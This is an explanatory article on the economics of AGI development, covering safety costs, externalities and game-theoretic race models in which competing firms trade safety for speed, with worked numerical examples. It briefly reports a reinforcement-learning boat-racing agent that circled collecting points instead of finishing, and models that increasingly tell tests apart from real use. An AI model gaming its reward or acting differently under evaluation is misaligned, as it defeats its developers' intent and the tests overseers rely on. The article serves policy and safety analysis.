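# Economic incentives for developing AGI slowly and rigorously versus racing with current architectures

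## What is being compared: slow and careful development against racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, mostly pursue it with one family of methods. They pretrain a large neural network, usually a transformer (a design Google researchers introduced in 2017), on huge datasets. Then they train it further with human feedback and with reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error from scores on its results. In debates about AGI, "current architectures" means systems of this kind, and "scaling" means improving them mainly by increasing computing power, data and model size.

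Many people argue that building AGI more slowly and carefully would be safer or sounder, but that this approach goes unfunded because it earns less. In the simplest version of the argument, careful training takes longer and costs more, while buyers pay for what a model can do now and investors pay for the prospect of more buyers. Money therefore goes to scaling, even if the slower approach would be better for everyone else.

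The point about cost goes back at least to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three worked at OpenAI. A company that wants a safe system has to pay for data curation, testing and reliability research. This work also delays the company if it could have used the same resources to build a less constrained system sooner. The company may also give up performance, as when a carmaker caps the speed of a self-driving car, or revenue, as when a company declines to build a facial recognition product. Together these make up the safety cost, often called the alignment tax.

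Buyers might well pay extra for a safer model if they could recognise one. Askell and colleagues doubt that most can, because a customer can no more inspect a complex model than aviation software. Capability is easier to see and easier to buy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insurance as a way of governing frontier AI, argues that research budgets for training keep growing because more data and computing power reliably improve a model. It adds that work on the problems that scaling leaves unsolved might serve a firm's long-term interests, but the race for market dominance limits how much of it a firm can do.

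The argument rests on the assumption that the careful method would work if someone paid for it. Whether it would work is a separate question, and the answer depends on the specific method.

### Pace and direction

"Slow and careful" runs together two choices. Pace is how fast developers build AI, and direction is which kind of AI they build.

Pace is a matter of degree. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic model of two AI firms, lets each firm choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Research direction depends more on what one believes about intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates "scaling maximalists", who think that more scaling, helped by AI systems that do research, could produce AGI within a few years, from "paradigm shift advocates", who think that deep learning is a sound foundation but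 needs significant work beyond scaling. Each camp includes people who want to go fast and people who want to go slow.

Fast development on current architectures is the default, and the data centres that the large developers have announced are a bet on it.

Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, recently slowed development while keeping current architectures. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei,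 Anthropic's chief executive, defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. He does not propose leaving current architectures or stopping development.

Developers can also race with a different architecture. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, has founded Ineffable Intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), many regarded Silver as one of the most dogmatic proponents of reinforcement learning, who held that only this method could produce an AI that surpasses human knowledge. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the venture capitalists Huang and Lin describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that learns without pretraining or imitation. The company's mission, "to make first contact with superintelligence", does not suggest that it plans to move slowly.

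Slow work on a different architecture is the hardest of the four to illustrate. The best candidate is AMI Labs, the start-up of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun has argued for loosely brain-inspired systems for decades, and AMI Labs is now building "world models", which learn to predict what follows from an action. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, reports that the company raised its money without any plans to generate revenue. That shows some patience, but LeCun's case against large language models is that they will not reach human-level AI, so the company is being patient for the sake of capability, and safety is at most a by-product. Ineffable also has no product and probably will not have one for quite some time, so a long wait for revenue does not clearly distinguish the two companies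 and is poor evidence of caution.

Speed does not rule out care by definition. The start-up Safe Superintelligence says it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them. Most of the dispute about racing depends on whether anyone can do both, which is an empirical question. Racing means hurrying because of rivals, so it is narrower than going fast. A firm with no rivals may still have reasons to hurry.

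### What "careful" can mean

Careful development means spending extra time or money to understand, test or constrain a system before training or releasing a stronger one. These practices differ considerably in cost and maturity.

The most modest option is to curate the training data by removing dangerous material, so that the model never learns, for example, how to make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, cites research in which such filtering worked. It adds that developers still make errors in curation and find it hard to do at scale.

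Developers can also raise capability in stages and test between them. Several have published "if-then" commitments, under which, for example, a company adds stronger security and monitoring if a model proves able to help novices build weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the highest risk tier until its safeguards meet a set standard. Staged testing depends on the quality of the tests, however, and Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

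A more demanding version of careful development would require understanding a model's internals before enlarging it. Interpretability research tries to work out which parts of a network produce which behaviour. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. Present techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. The science needed for full understanding does not exist yet, so a developer that insisted on it could not yet enlarge its models.

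Mathematical guarantees would go further by proving that a system has some safety property, such as never taking a certain class of action. Bengio and colleagues think verification tools could give more confidence than testing can, but current tools also depend on assumptions, and the systems they cover rarely perform as well as ordinary ones.

The last idea is the oldest. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. A similar modern proposal is a system that learns gradually from its own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly in this way. They describe agents with a continuous stream of experience over a long period, like a person's,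 rather than short, disconnected episodes.

There is a serious argument that an AI raised like a child would be more dangerous than one built by scaling. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher whom Transformer interviewed, points out that a model trained on a vast sample of human writing picks up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learns only from reward has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents trained to play a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Marblestone thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first.

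The funding argument depends partly on whether careful development keeps current architectures or replaces them. A developer can add data curation, staged tests and interpretability work to a current architecture, and the main drawback is delay. Childlike learning requires a different kind of system, and strong guarantees may well require one too. Developers would then also have to give up methods that already work for a disputed gain in safety.

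### Four economic ideas

The rest of the argument is economics, and it needs only a few concepts.

Discounting means valuing future money at less than the same amount today, because money in hand can be invested and the future is uncertain. At a discount rate r, a sum X that arrives in t years is worth X / (1 + r)^t today. Every delay therefore costs a firm money, even if it has no competitors.

In a race, the firm that leads the market when a decisive level of capability is reached earns extra profit. Askell and colleagues list the usual reasons why leading might pay: the first firm can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. They also acknowledge that the advantage may not exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and enter with a better idea of the market and its rules, and some economists think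 these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If so, firms are under less pressure to cut corners. The race may also have no finish line, so that the leader has to keep defending its position, but firms would still be rewarded for speed.

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action, such as pollution, that falls on others and that the person therefore doesn't take into account. Externalities create a gap between an investment's private return, which is what the investor gains, and its social return, which is what everyone gains or loses. Careful development has a lower private return than social return because much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on outsiders, and because rivals can use a developer's published safety techniques for free.

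Bengio and colleagues apply this to AI in their discussion of market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is a system that people use to create intimate images of someone without consent, which causes the victim psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. Competition also discourages caution, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Governments that see AI as strategically important may face the same trade-off when they compete with each other. Bengio and colleagues word these claims cautiously ("may create a mismatch") and don't estimate the size of the effect.

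Externalities can distort the direction of innovation as well as its pace. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises work by the economist Daron Acemoglu showing that externalities, differences in profit margins and other market failures can systematically push innovation away from the kind of technology that would be best for society.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real company. Suppose the prize is worth 100, careful development would delay it by a year, and the discount rate is 10%.

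A lone firm that takes the extra year receives 100 / 1.1, or about 91 in today's money, so the delay costs it about 9%. It would break even if the extra year of careful work raised the value of the finished product from 100 to 110, which greater reliability might well do.

If the firm has one equal rival and both go ahead immediately, each has a 50% chance of the prize and an expected value of 50. If waiting while its rival went ahead cut the firm's chance to 20%, its expected value would be 0.2 × 91, or about 18.

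| Situation | Expected value without the delay | Expected value with the delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone firm | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| One of two equal rivals, waiting alone | 50 | 18 | 64% |
| One of two equal rivals, both waiting | 50 | 45 | 9% |

Discounting accounts for fewer than 5 of the 32 points the firm loses when only it waits, and the rest comes from its lower chance of winning. For the firm to break even, careful development would have to raise the prize's value to 275, compared with 110 for a firm with no rivals.

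Most of what the careful firm loses by delaying goes to its rival. The rival's chance of winning rises to 80%, and its expected value rises from 50 to 80. The two firms together therefore lose less than 2 points from the delay, and the careful firm's own loss is many times that.

This result depends on the drop from 50% to 20%. If the odds fell only to 45%, the firm would still have an expected value of about 41, and waiting would look like an ordinary business expense. But a year is a long time in this industry. Amodei called even six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

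Suppose also that a rushed system has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs 1,000 in total, of which the firm itself would bear 20 in damages and lost sales. If a year of care halves the chance of an accident, it reduces the expected harm from 100 to 50, and the firm receives 1 of the 50 saved.

The harm barely figures in the firm's calculation. In a race, a firm that waits alone gives up 32 to save itself 1. A firm with no rivals would still give up 9 to save 1, so on these numbers it would skip the extra year, even though that year would spare society 50. Rivals would also lose by agreeing to wait together, since each would give up nearly 5. The people who would gain most from the delay are outsiders with no say in the decision.

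Some harms would also reach the developers. A catastrophe that destroyed the industry would end every firm's profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this possibility, but even in that model each developer bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

The firm would have more reason to wait if it bore a larger share of the harm. In the example, the lone firm takes the extra year once it has to bear about 18% of the cost of an accident, while a firm whose competitors would not wait does so only at about 64%. Askell and colleagues use much the same reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of their failures. It is harder to make AI developers bear these costs. Responsibility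 for an accident may be spread over the developer, the company that built the application and the user, and victims may be unable to trace the harm to any one design choice. Even if a court assigned all the blame to the developer, it could not collect more than the developer owns.

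## The case that competition makes care unprofitable

In the worked example, a firm's chance of the prize was assumed to fall from 50% to 20% if it waited alone. Economists and philosophers have built models in which each firm chooses how careful to be, and its chance of winning depends on every firm's choice. In the best-known of these models, the firms take risks that none of them wants.

The argument doesn't require any developer to be reckless. Suppose every developer would prefer a slower race with more testing, but one cuts its testing to release sooner. It gains an advantage over the others, so they cut their testing to catch up. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, all the companies then invest less in safety than they would like and end up in much the same relative positions as before.

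The simplest version of this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing in this form and then disputes it, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This objection matters because one player's restraint never changes the other's best move in a true prisoner's dilemma, but it often does in richer models where firms choose how fast to go.

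### From patent races to AI races

The argument comes from the economics of patents. Gan names Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) among its precursors. In their models, several firms spend money on the same invention. The date when each firm succeeds is random but tends to come sooner if the firm spends more, and the first to succeed takes the reward.

When a firm spends more, the invention arrives sooner and the firm is more likely to get the reward. Society benefits only from the earlier arrival, since it matters little to anyone else which firm holds the patent. The money firms spend on overtaking each other is therefore largely wasted, and together they can easily spend too much. Loury also found that each firm spends less as rivals enter, though the invention still tends to arrive sooner because more firms are looking for it.

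Too much haste in a patent race wastes money. To support an argument about AI safety, a race model must also include a way for haste to cause a disaster.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team gets a random capability c, with every value between 0 and some maximum µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

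A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, most gaps in capability between teams are too wide for a careless team to close by dropping its precautions. These gaps narrow as µ falls, until the outcome depends mainly on which team takes the fewest precautions.

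Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

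- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/µ.
- If it wins, its AI is more dangerous by ε. It wins one time in n, so this costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If that value is greater than 1, they take full precautions.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives s = 1/2, so half of all races end in disaster. Each team wins half the time and half of its wins are disasters, so its expected value is 0.25. If both teams took full precautions, each would have an expected value of 0.5.

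Neither team gains by taking full precautions alone. If its rival stayed at 1/2, the cautious team would win only one race in eight, and its expected value would halve to 0.125. The risk of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%, because the careless rival would win the other seven. If both teams started with full precautions, either could raise its expected value from 0.5 to 0.54 by slipping to about 82% safety. The other would respond, and the two would keep reducing their precautions in what Armstrong and colleagues call a ratchet.

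They solve two further cases. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a limit of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
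|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These numbers are useful for comparing rows and columns, but they are not forecasts, since nobody can measure e or µ for real companies.

More teams raise the risk because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. In the first case, cutting precautions by ε improves a team's chances by ε/µ however many rivals it has, while the expected loss, ε/n, shrinks as the number of teams grows. With five teams, each expects that another team's AI will probably decide the outcome, so its own precautions seem hardly worth the lower chance of winning.

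Teams can become less careful when each knows its own capability. A team that knows it is weak expects to win rarely, so it has little to lose by cutting its precautions. The weak teams' cuts bring all the scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut, and stronger teams cut too. In the race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so even the most capable team possible is only as careful as every team was without any information about capability.

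When all capabilities are public, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without falling behind, which means full precautions when it is far ahead and almost none in a close race. In the two-team race, the average lead is only a third of the full range of capability.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to reality, since teams knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish benchmark scores and sell products that competitors can test, so the industry has probably moved towards the public-information case, which is more dangerous in this model.

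Both results have exceptions. With less hostility, public information can be safer than private, as the third row shows. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and reducing hostility through shared discoveries and joint projects. A windfall clause, in which a developer promises in advance to share extraordinary profits, would have a similar effect. Armstrong and colleagues think the best option may be to steer research towards approaches where teams gain little by taking risks, since the technology largely determines how much they gain. An approach in which carelessness didn't speed up development would remove the danger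 of the race without slowing any team down.

### One budget for speed and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team picks its level of safety without a budget, and the race is decided instantly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes both budgets and time. Firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

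*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), an earlier version of the work presented at a seminar, gives more of the mechanism. Each firm finishes at a random time, which tends to be sooner the more it spends on speed. The danger depends on the winner's ratio of speed to safety. If the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe, every firm suffers a large loss. Otherwise, the winner takes the prize.

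New rivals then have two opposite effects on a firm's speed. As in Loury's patent race, a firm in a crowded field has less reason to hurry, because its own effort hardly changes who wins, and it may also have fewer resources. But the firm bears the added danger of its own speed only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely, so it also has less reason to slow down. This is the same effect as the ε/n in the 2013 model. The second effect only partly offsets the first, so each firm slows down, but the industry as a whole still goes faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed.

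A toy race with invented numbers, separate from the published model, shows how the results fit together. Suppose an industry would reach AGI in a year on average if it spent everything on speed. Its firms share the resources equally and discount the future at 5% a year. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the chance that its AGI causes a disaster equals the share of its resources that it spends on speed. Safe AGI pays the winner 100, and a disaster costs every firm 100. In equilibrium:

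| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | +77 |
| 2 | 21% | +18 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −8 |
| 5 | 28% | −13 |

The payoff falls quickly because the firms split one prize, but each suffers the full harm of any disaster. With more than three firms, every firm would be better off if AGI never arrived. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms in their model. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI, and above it they race even though they expect to lose.

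Firms stay in such a race because leaving doesn't protect them. If one of the five in the example dropped out and the others carried on as before, it would still face the 28% chance of disaster but would lose its chance of the prize. Its expected payoff would fall from −13 to −28. Dziuda told her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". She and her colleagues think this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it.

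In the published model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raises the risk if there are more firms than that.

The toy race suggests why. AGI ends the race, so a firm that speeds up gives up whatever the rest of the race was worth to it. With two firms, each expects to gain from the rest of the race, and more resources make it worth more by bringing that gain closer. Each firm becomes slightly less willing to take risks to finish first and spends more of its budget on safety. With five firms, each expects a loss, and more resources bring that loss closer, so a firm has even less to preserve by holding back. Doubling every firm's resources lowers the danger from 21.4% to 20.8% with two firms and raises it from 27.8% to 28.2% with five. The shifts are small, but they go in opposite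 directions, which is a problem for proposals to make AI safer simply by restricting computing power.

A firm can also profit from promising to slow down. If one of the two firms in the toy race binds itself to spend 15% of its resources on speed, its rival's best response is to cut its own share from 21% to just under 20%. The rival now faces a slower and less dangerous competitor, so it has less reason to force an early finish. The expected value of the firm that made the promise rises from 14.6 to 15.0 in today's money, and the chance of disaster falls to 18%. The gain depends on the rival's response, because if the rival stayed at 21%, the firm's expected value would fall to 12.8.

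So the promise benefits the firm that makes it if rivals believe it and slow down enough in response. Rivals have reason to doubt it, because a firm that could secretly break its promise would want to speed up again. The rival also gains more than the firm that makes the promise, with its expected value rising from 14.6 to 21.7, so each firm would rather the other went first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that firms sometimes benefit from credible commitments, but Gan warns that rivals' responses depend on the structure of the prize and may not reinforce one developer's restraint.

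If a rule binds every company, none has to be the first to take more care. Bueno de Mesquita concludes from this that a company asking for industry-wide regulation need not be acting out of public spirit, since a common constraint also relieves the competitive pressure on the company itself.

The policy results follow the same pattern, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that each measure can improve welfare in some environments. Mergers can help by reducing the number of firms. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. A public AGI project could also help if it put safety first rather than joining the race as another fast competitor, because it would offer a less dangerous route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious.

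### Changing the assumptions

Nearly all of this assumes that one firm wins and that only the winner's precautions matter. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead models a race in which every firm deploys a working system and chooses how loosely to restrain it. Looser restraints make a system stronger, but past some unknown threshold the system destroys everyone. The risk to everyone therefore depends on the firm that restrains its system least.

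A firm that is more careful than its least careful rival gives up competitive strength without making anyone safer, so it takes less care until it matches that rival. All the firms, even those that value safety highly, end up taking the same amount of care, which depends only on the firm that most wants to win.

In Polborn's model, however, adding competitors to a race makes it safer. A firm at the limit bears the full loss from a disaster if it takes another step, and that step is less likely to win when there are more rivals. Polborn finds that two firms are the most dangerous number, and that a lone developer would be safer, provided that no firm values winning more than it fears disaster. Going from five firms to two would therefore make the race more dangerous in this model, although it helps in his joint model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda.

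Which model is more accurate depends on what happens after the first AGI is built. If it lets its owner stop everyone else, only the winner's precautions matter and mergers look sensible. If several companies reach AGI within months of each other and any of their systems could cause a catastrophe, Polborn's assumption is more accurate. American frontier developers are close enough together that the second possibility deserves at least as much weight as the first.

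In both settings, it matters how much a small lead is worth. Suppose the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. With two firms, Polborn's formula gives a 7% risk of catastrophe if a firm that is 10% stronger than its rival has a 57% chance of winning, and a 42% risk if the same lead gives it a 95% chance. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, and total recklessness by every firm is always an equilibrium too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models states rather than companies, also finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads bring large advantages.

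The pressure to race doesn't depend on there being a single winner, because Polborn's formula applies equally well when firms divide a market, as long as the strongest takes a disproportionate share. If customers split their business fairly evenly among systems of slightly different quality, most of the pressure disappears.

Firms can face pressure to cut corners even when speed and safety don't share a budget. In Polborn's model, restraint requires no spending, but firms still race because restraint makes their systems weaker. Without a shared budget, only the argument about extra resources no longer applies. The pressure goes away only if care makes the product better. If safety work raised a team's score in the 2013 model, the most careful team would win, and competition would push every team to take more precautions until further precautions began to slow them down. The case that competition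 makes care unprofitable therefore applies only to care that sets a firm back in the race more than it helps.

Most of these models also give the firms equal resources. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines what happens when a government or cloud provider favours one of them. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the race as safe as the sponsor wants, because the favoured firm has enough resources to win while being careful. Making computing cheaper for every firm can make the race less safe if more powerful systems take much more effort to make safe. For a targeted subsidy to work, the sponsor would have to pick the right firm, and that firm would have to use its advantage to improve safety.

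Another assumption is that a disaster hits everyone alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this furthest. In its model, a firm deciding when to deploy compares going first with letting a rival go first. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so even an enormous catastrophe has no deterrent effect. This result requires the rival's system to be as dangerous as the firm's own. In the other models, a firm's own haste adds to the danger, which gives it some reason to be careful, though too little.

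If a disaster instead harmed only the firm that caused it, any firm could guarantee itself a payoff of zero by leaving, so none would knowingly race at an expected loss. In the toy race with five firms, the chance of disaster would fall from 28% to 23%. Competition would still make firms less careful than a lone developer, but they would no longer be in a race that all of them would prefer to abolish. For accidents short of catastrophe, it is more realistic to assume that only the responsible firm is harmed, if courts and customers can identify it.

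The last assumption is that firms earn nothing until AGI arrives. Gan deliberately leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoff, and the 2013 and 2026 models also focus on the final prize. Real developers sell subscriptions and computing services along the way. This income makes them more patient if customers stay with them through a delay, but less patient if customers leave for whichever company has the newest model. If each of the five firms in the toy race earned a secure 5 a year until AGI arrived, the chance of disaster would fall from 28% to 21%, because ending the race would also end that income. If the same total income went to firms in proportion to their spending on speed, the chance of disaster would rise to 41%.

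## How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Rivalry accounts for only part of the speed of a race, because discounting gives even a lone firm a reason to hurry. Gan calculates how large that part is by comparing the pace that rival firms choose separately with the pace they would choose together. The result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is.

### A takeoff with three uses of computing power

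Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm's computing power doubles every six months, and the firm divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The safety share stays at 5%, so a firm that does less capability research serves more customers. Each firm chooses one capability research share for the whole period, and at a share of 50% the takeoff lasts 18 months.

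If a firm halves its research share to 25%, the takeoff still lasts only 22 months, because research has diminishing returns and a slower firm has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

In the model, the danger of losing control over AI comes partly from running existing systems and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both risks, and a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Delay allows more of this knowledge to build up, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only make a catastrophe more likely.

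The total hazard, H, is the danger added up over the whole takeoff. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The "value of a month", V, is the amount by which H falls if every firm takes one month longer. At the 18-month pace, another month lowers H by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through extra exposure. V is therefore roughly 0.083, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

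V shrinks as firms slow down, because the more they learn, the less danger is left to remove. Firms keep slowing down until another month of delay is no longer worth its cost. "The hurdle" is Gan's term for the smallest V that justifies another month.

### Three hurdles

A catastrophe would wipe out every firm. Without one, each firm ends up with a business worth B, and one firm also wins a prize worth Π. Firms discount the future at r per month.

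Suppose a common rule makes every firm wait another month. Each firm loses r to discounting, but its chance of winning the prize stays the same. The hazard falls by V, so the wait is worthwhile if V is at least r.

Now suppose firms choose separately, but a lottery decides who gets the prize. A firm that waits a month still loses r, but it slows only one of N systems, so the hazard falls by V/N. The firm therefore waits if V is at least Nr. Its rivals gain as much from the lower hazard as it does, but it ignores their gain, which is the externality in the model.

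In a race, waiting also lowers a firm's chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. Among equal firms, a month's delay reduces a firm's expected value by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's final value. The firm therefore waits only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which means V must be at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

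Gan uses three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these numbers, a month's delay lowers a firm's chance of the prize from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which reduces its expected value by 2.5%. Discounting brings the total loss to 2.75%. Since the firm's own delay produces only a third of V, V has to be three times that loss, or about 8.3%.

| Situation | Hurdle | Value of the hurdle | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
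|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | r | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate firms, prize by lottery | Nr | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race for the prize | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The common rule in the table maximises the firms' joint profits. It excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else and what customers would lose by waiting for better AI.

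The 69-month figure also depends on the generous assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months for almost six years, growing nearly 3,000-fold, while firms spend almost none of it on better models. Investors might well stop paying for new chips long before then. If the rule could delay AI by at most 12 months, the best outcome would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe. That is still a large improvement on 75%, but much smaller than the improvement without the 12-month limit.

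### Dividing up the risk

Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest for the prize accounts for 39%, about 65% or 91% of this reduction, depending on how it is calculated.

If the contest ends first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 63 points of the 69-point gap, or 91%. If instead each firm first counts all the harm its haste does to the industry while the contest continues, the hurdle drops to 2.75%, firms spend 3.1% of their computing power on research, and the risk falls to 33%. Ending the contest then removes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

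The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. Ignoring the harm to rivals triples the weight a firm gives to every private reason for speed, including the prize. Removing either force would slow firms down a great deal, so the 91% figure is misleading by itself.

The shares also depend on how dangerous AI is. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks to 21 points. The contest then accounts for 69% or 20% of the gap (44% on average), so the externality matters slightly more.

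Below a chance of about 12%, the model can explain the speed without a contest. At 10%, the value of a month at the 18-month pace is 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that separate firms require even when a lottery decides the prize. Scaling the model down to 5% suggests that separate firms would finish in about 15 months with or without a contest, while a common rule would choose about 22. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general. Someone who accepts such low figures should expect a fast takeoff even if the race for the prize ended.

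### More firms, and firms that publish everything

Adding firms raises the hurdle, because each firm ignores a larger share of the harm and has more rivals to take the prize from. Research cannot exceed 95%, since 5% always goes to safety.

| Firms | Hurdle | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
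| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, each firm slows down as rivals enter. Part of the disagreement comes from the table's assumption that a fixed amount of danger is divided among the firms, so each new entrant makes the existing systems less dangerous. If each system kept its own danger, the hurdle would be 7.5% with two firms, 8.3% with three and 8.0% with four, and firms would have little reason to speed up after the third entered. The total risk would still rise because more firms would be building dangerous systems. That rise is consistent with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results but conflicts with Polborn's finding that the danger is greatest with two firms.

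If all firms published every capability finding immediately, they would have no reason to race, because nobody could get ahead, so speed would not improve anyone's chance of the prize. The externality would also disappear. With three firms working from the same findings, extra research by one would bring the whole industry forward by a third as much as the same increase by all three, and would add a third as much danger. The firm would therefore weigh the full danger of each month saved against the discounting it avoids, and the hurdle would fall to r, as under a common rule.

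In practice, firms would publish late, hold back their best results and reveal their findings to foreign competitors. A firm would also have a strong motive to cheat, since secret progress is most valuable when everyone else is publishing. The only danger included in the model is loss of control, so it leaves out harm from people who misuse the published findings.

Racing firms offset part of the benefit of more safety work by going faster. If every firm had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing firms would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. A common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4%. Firms also go faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which adds audits but no speed limit, will not slow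 the race.

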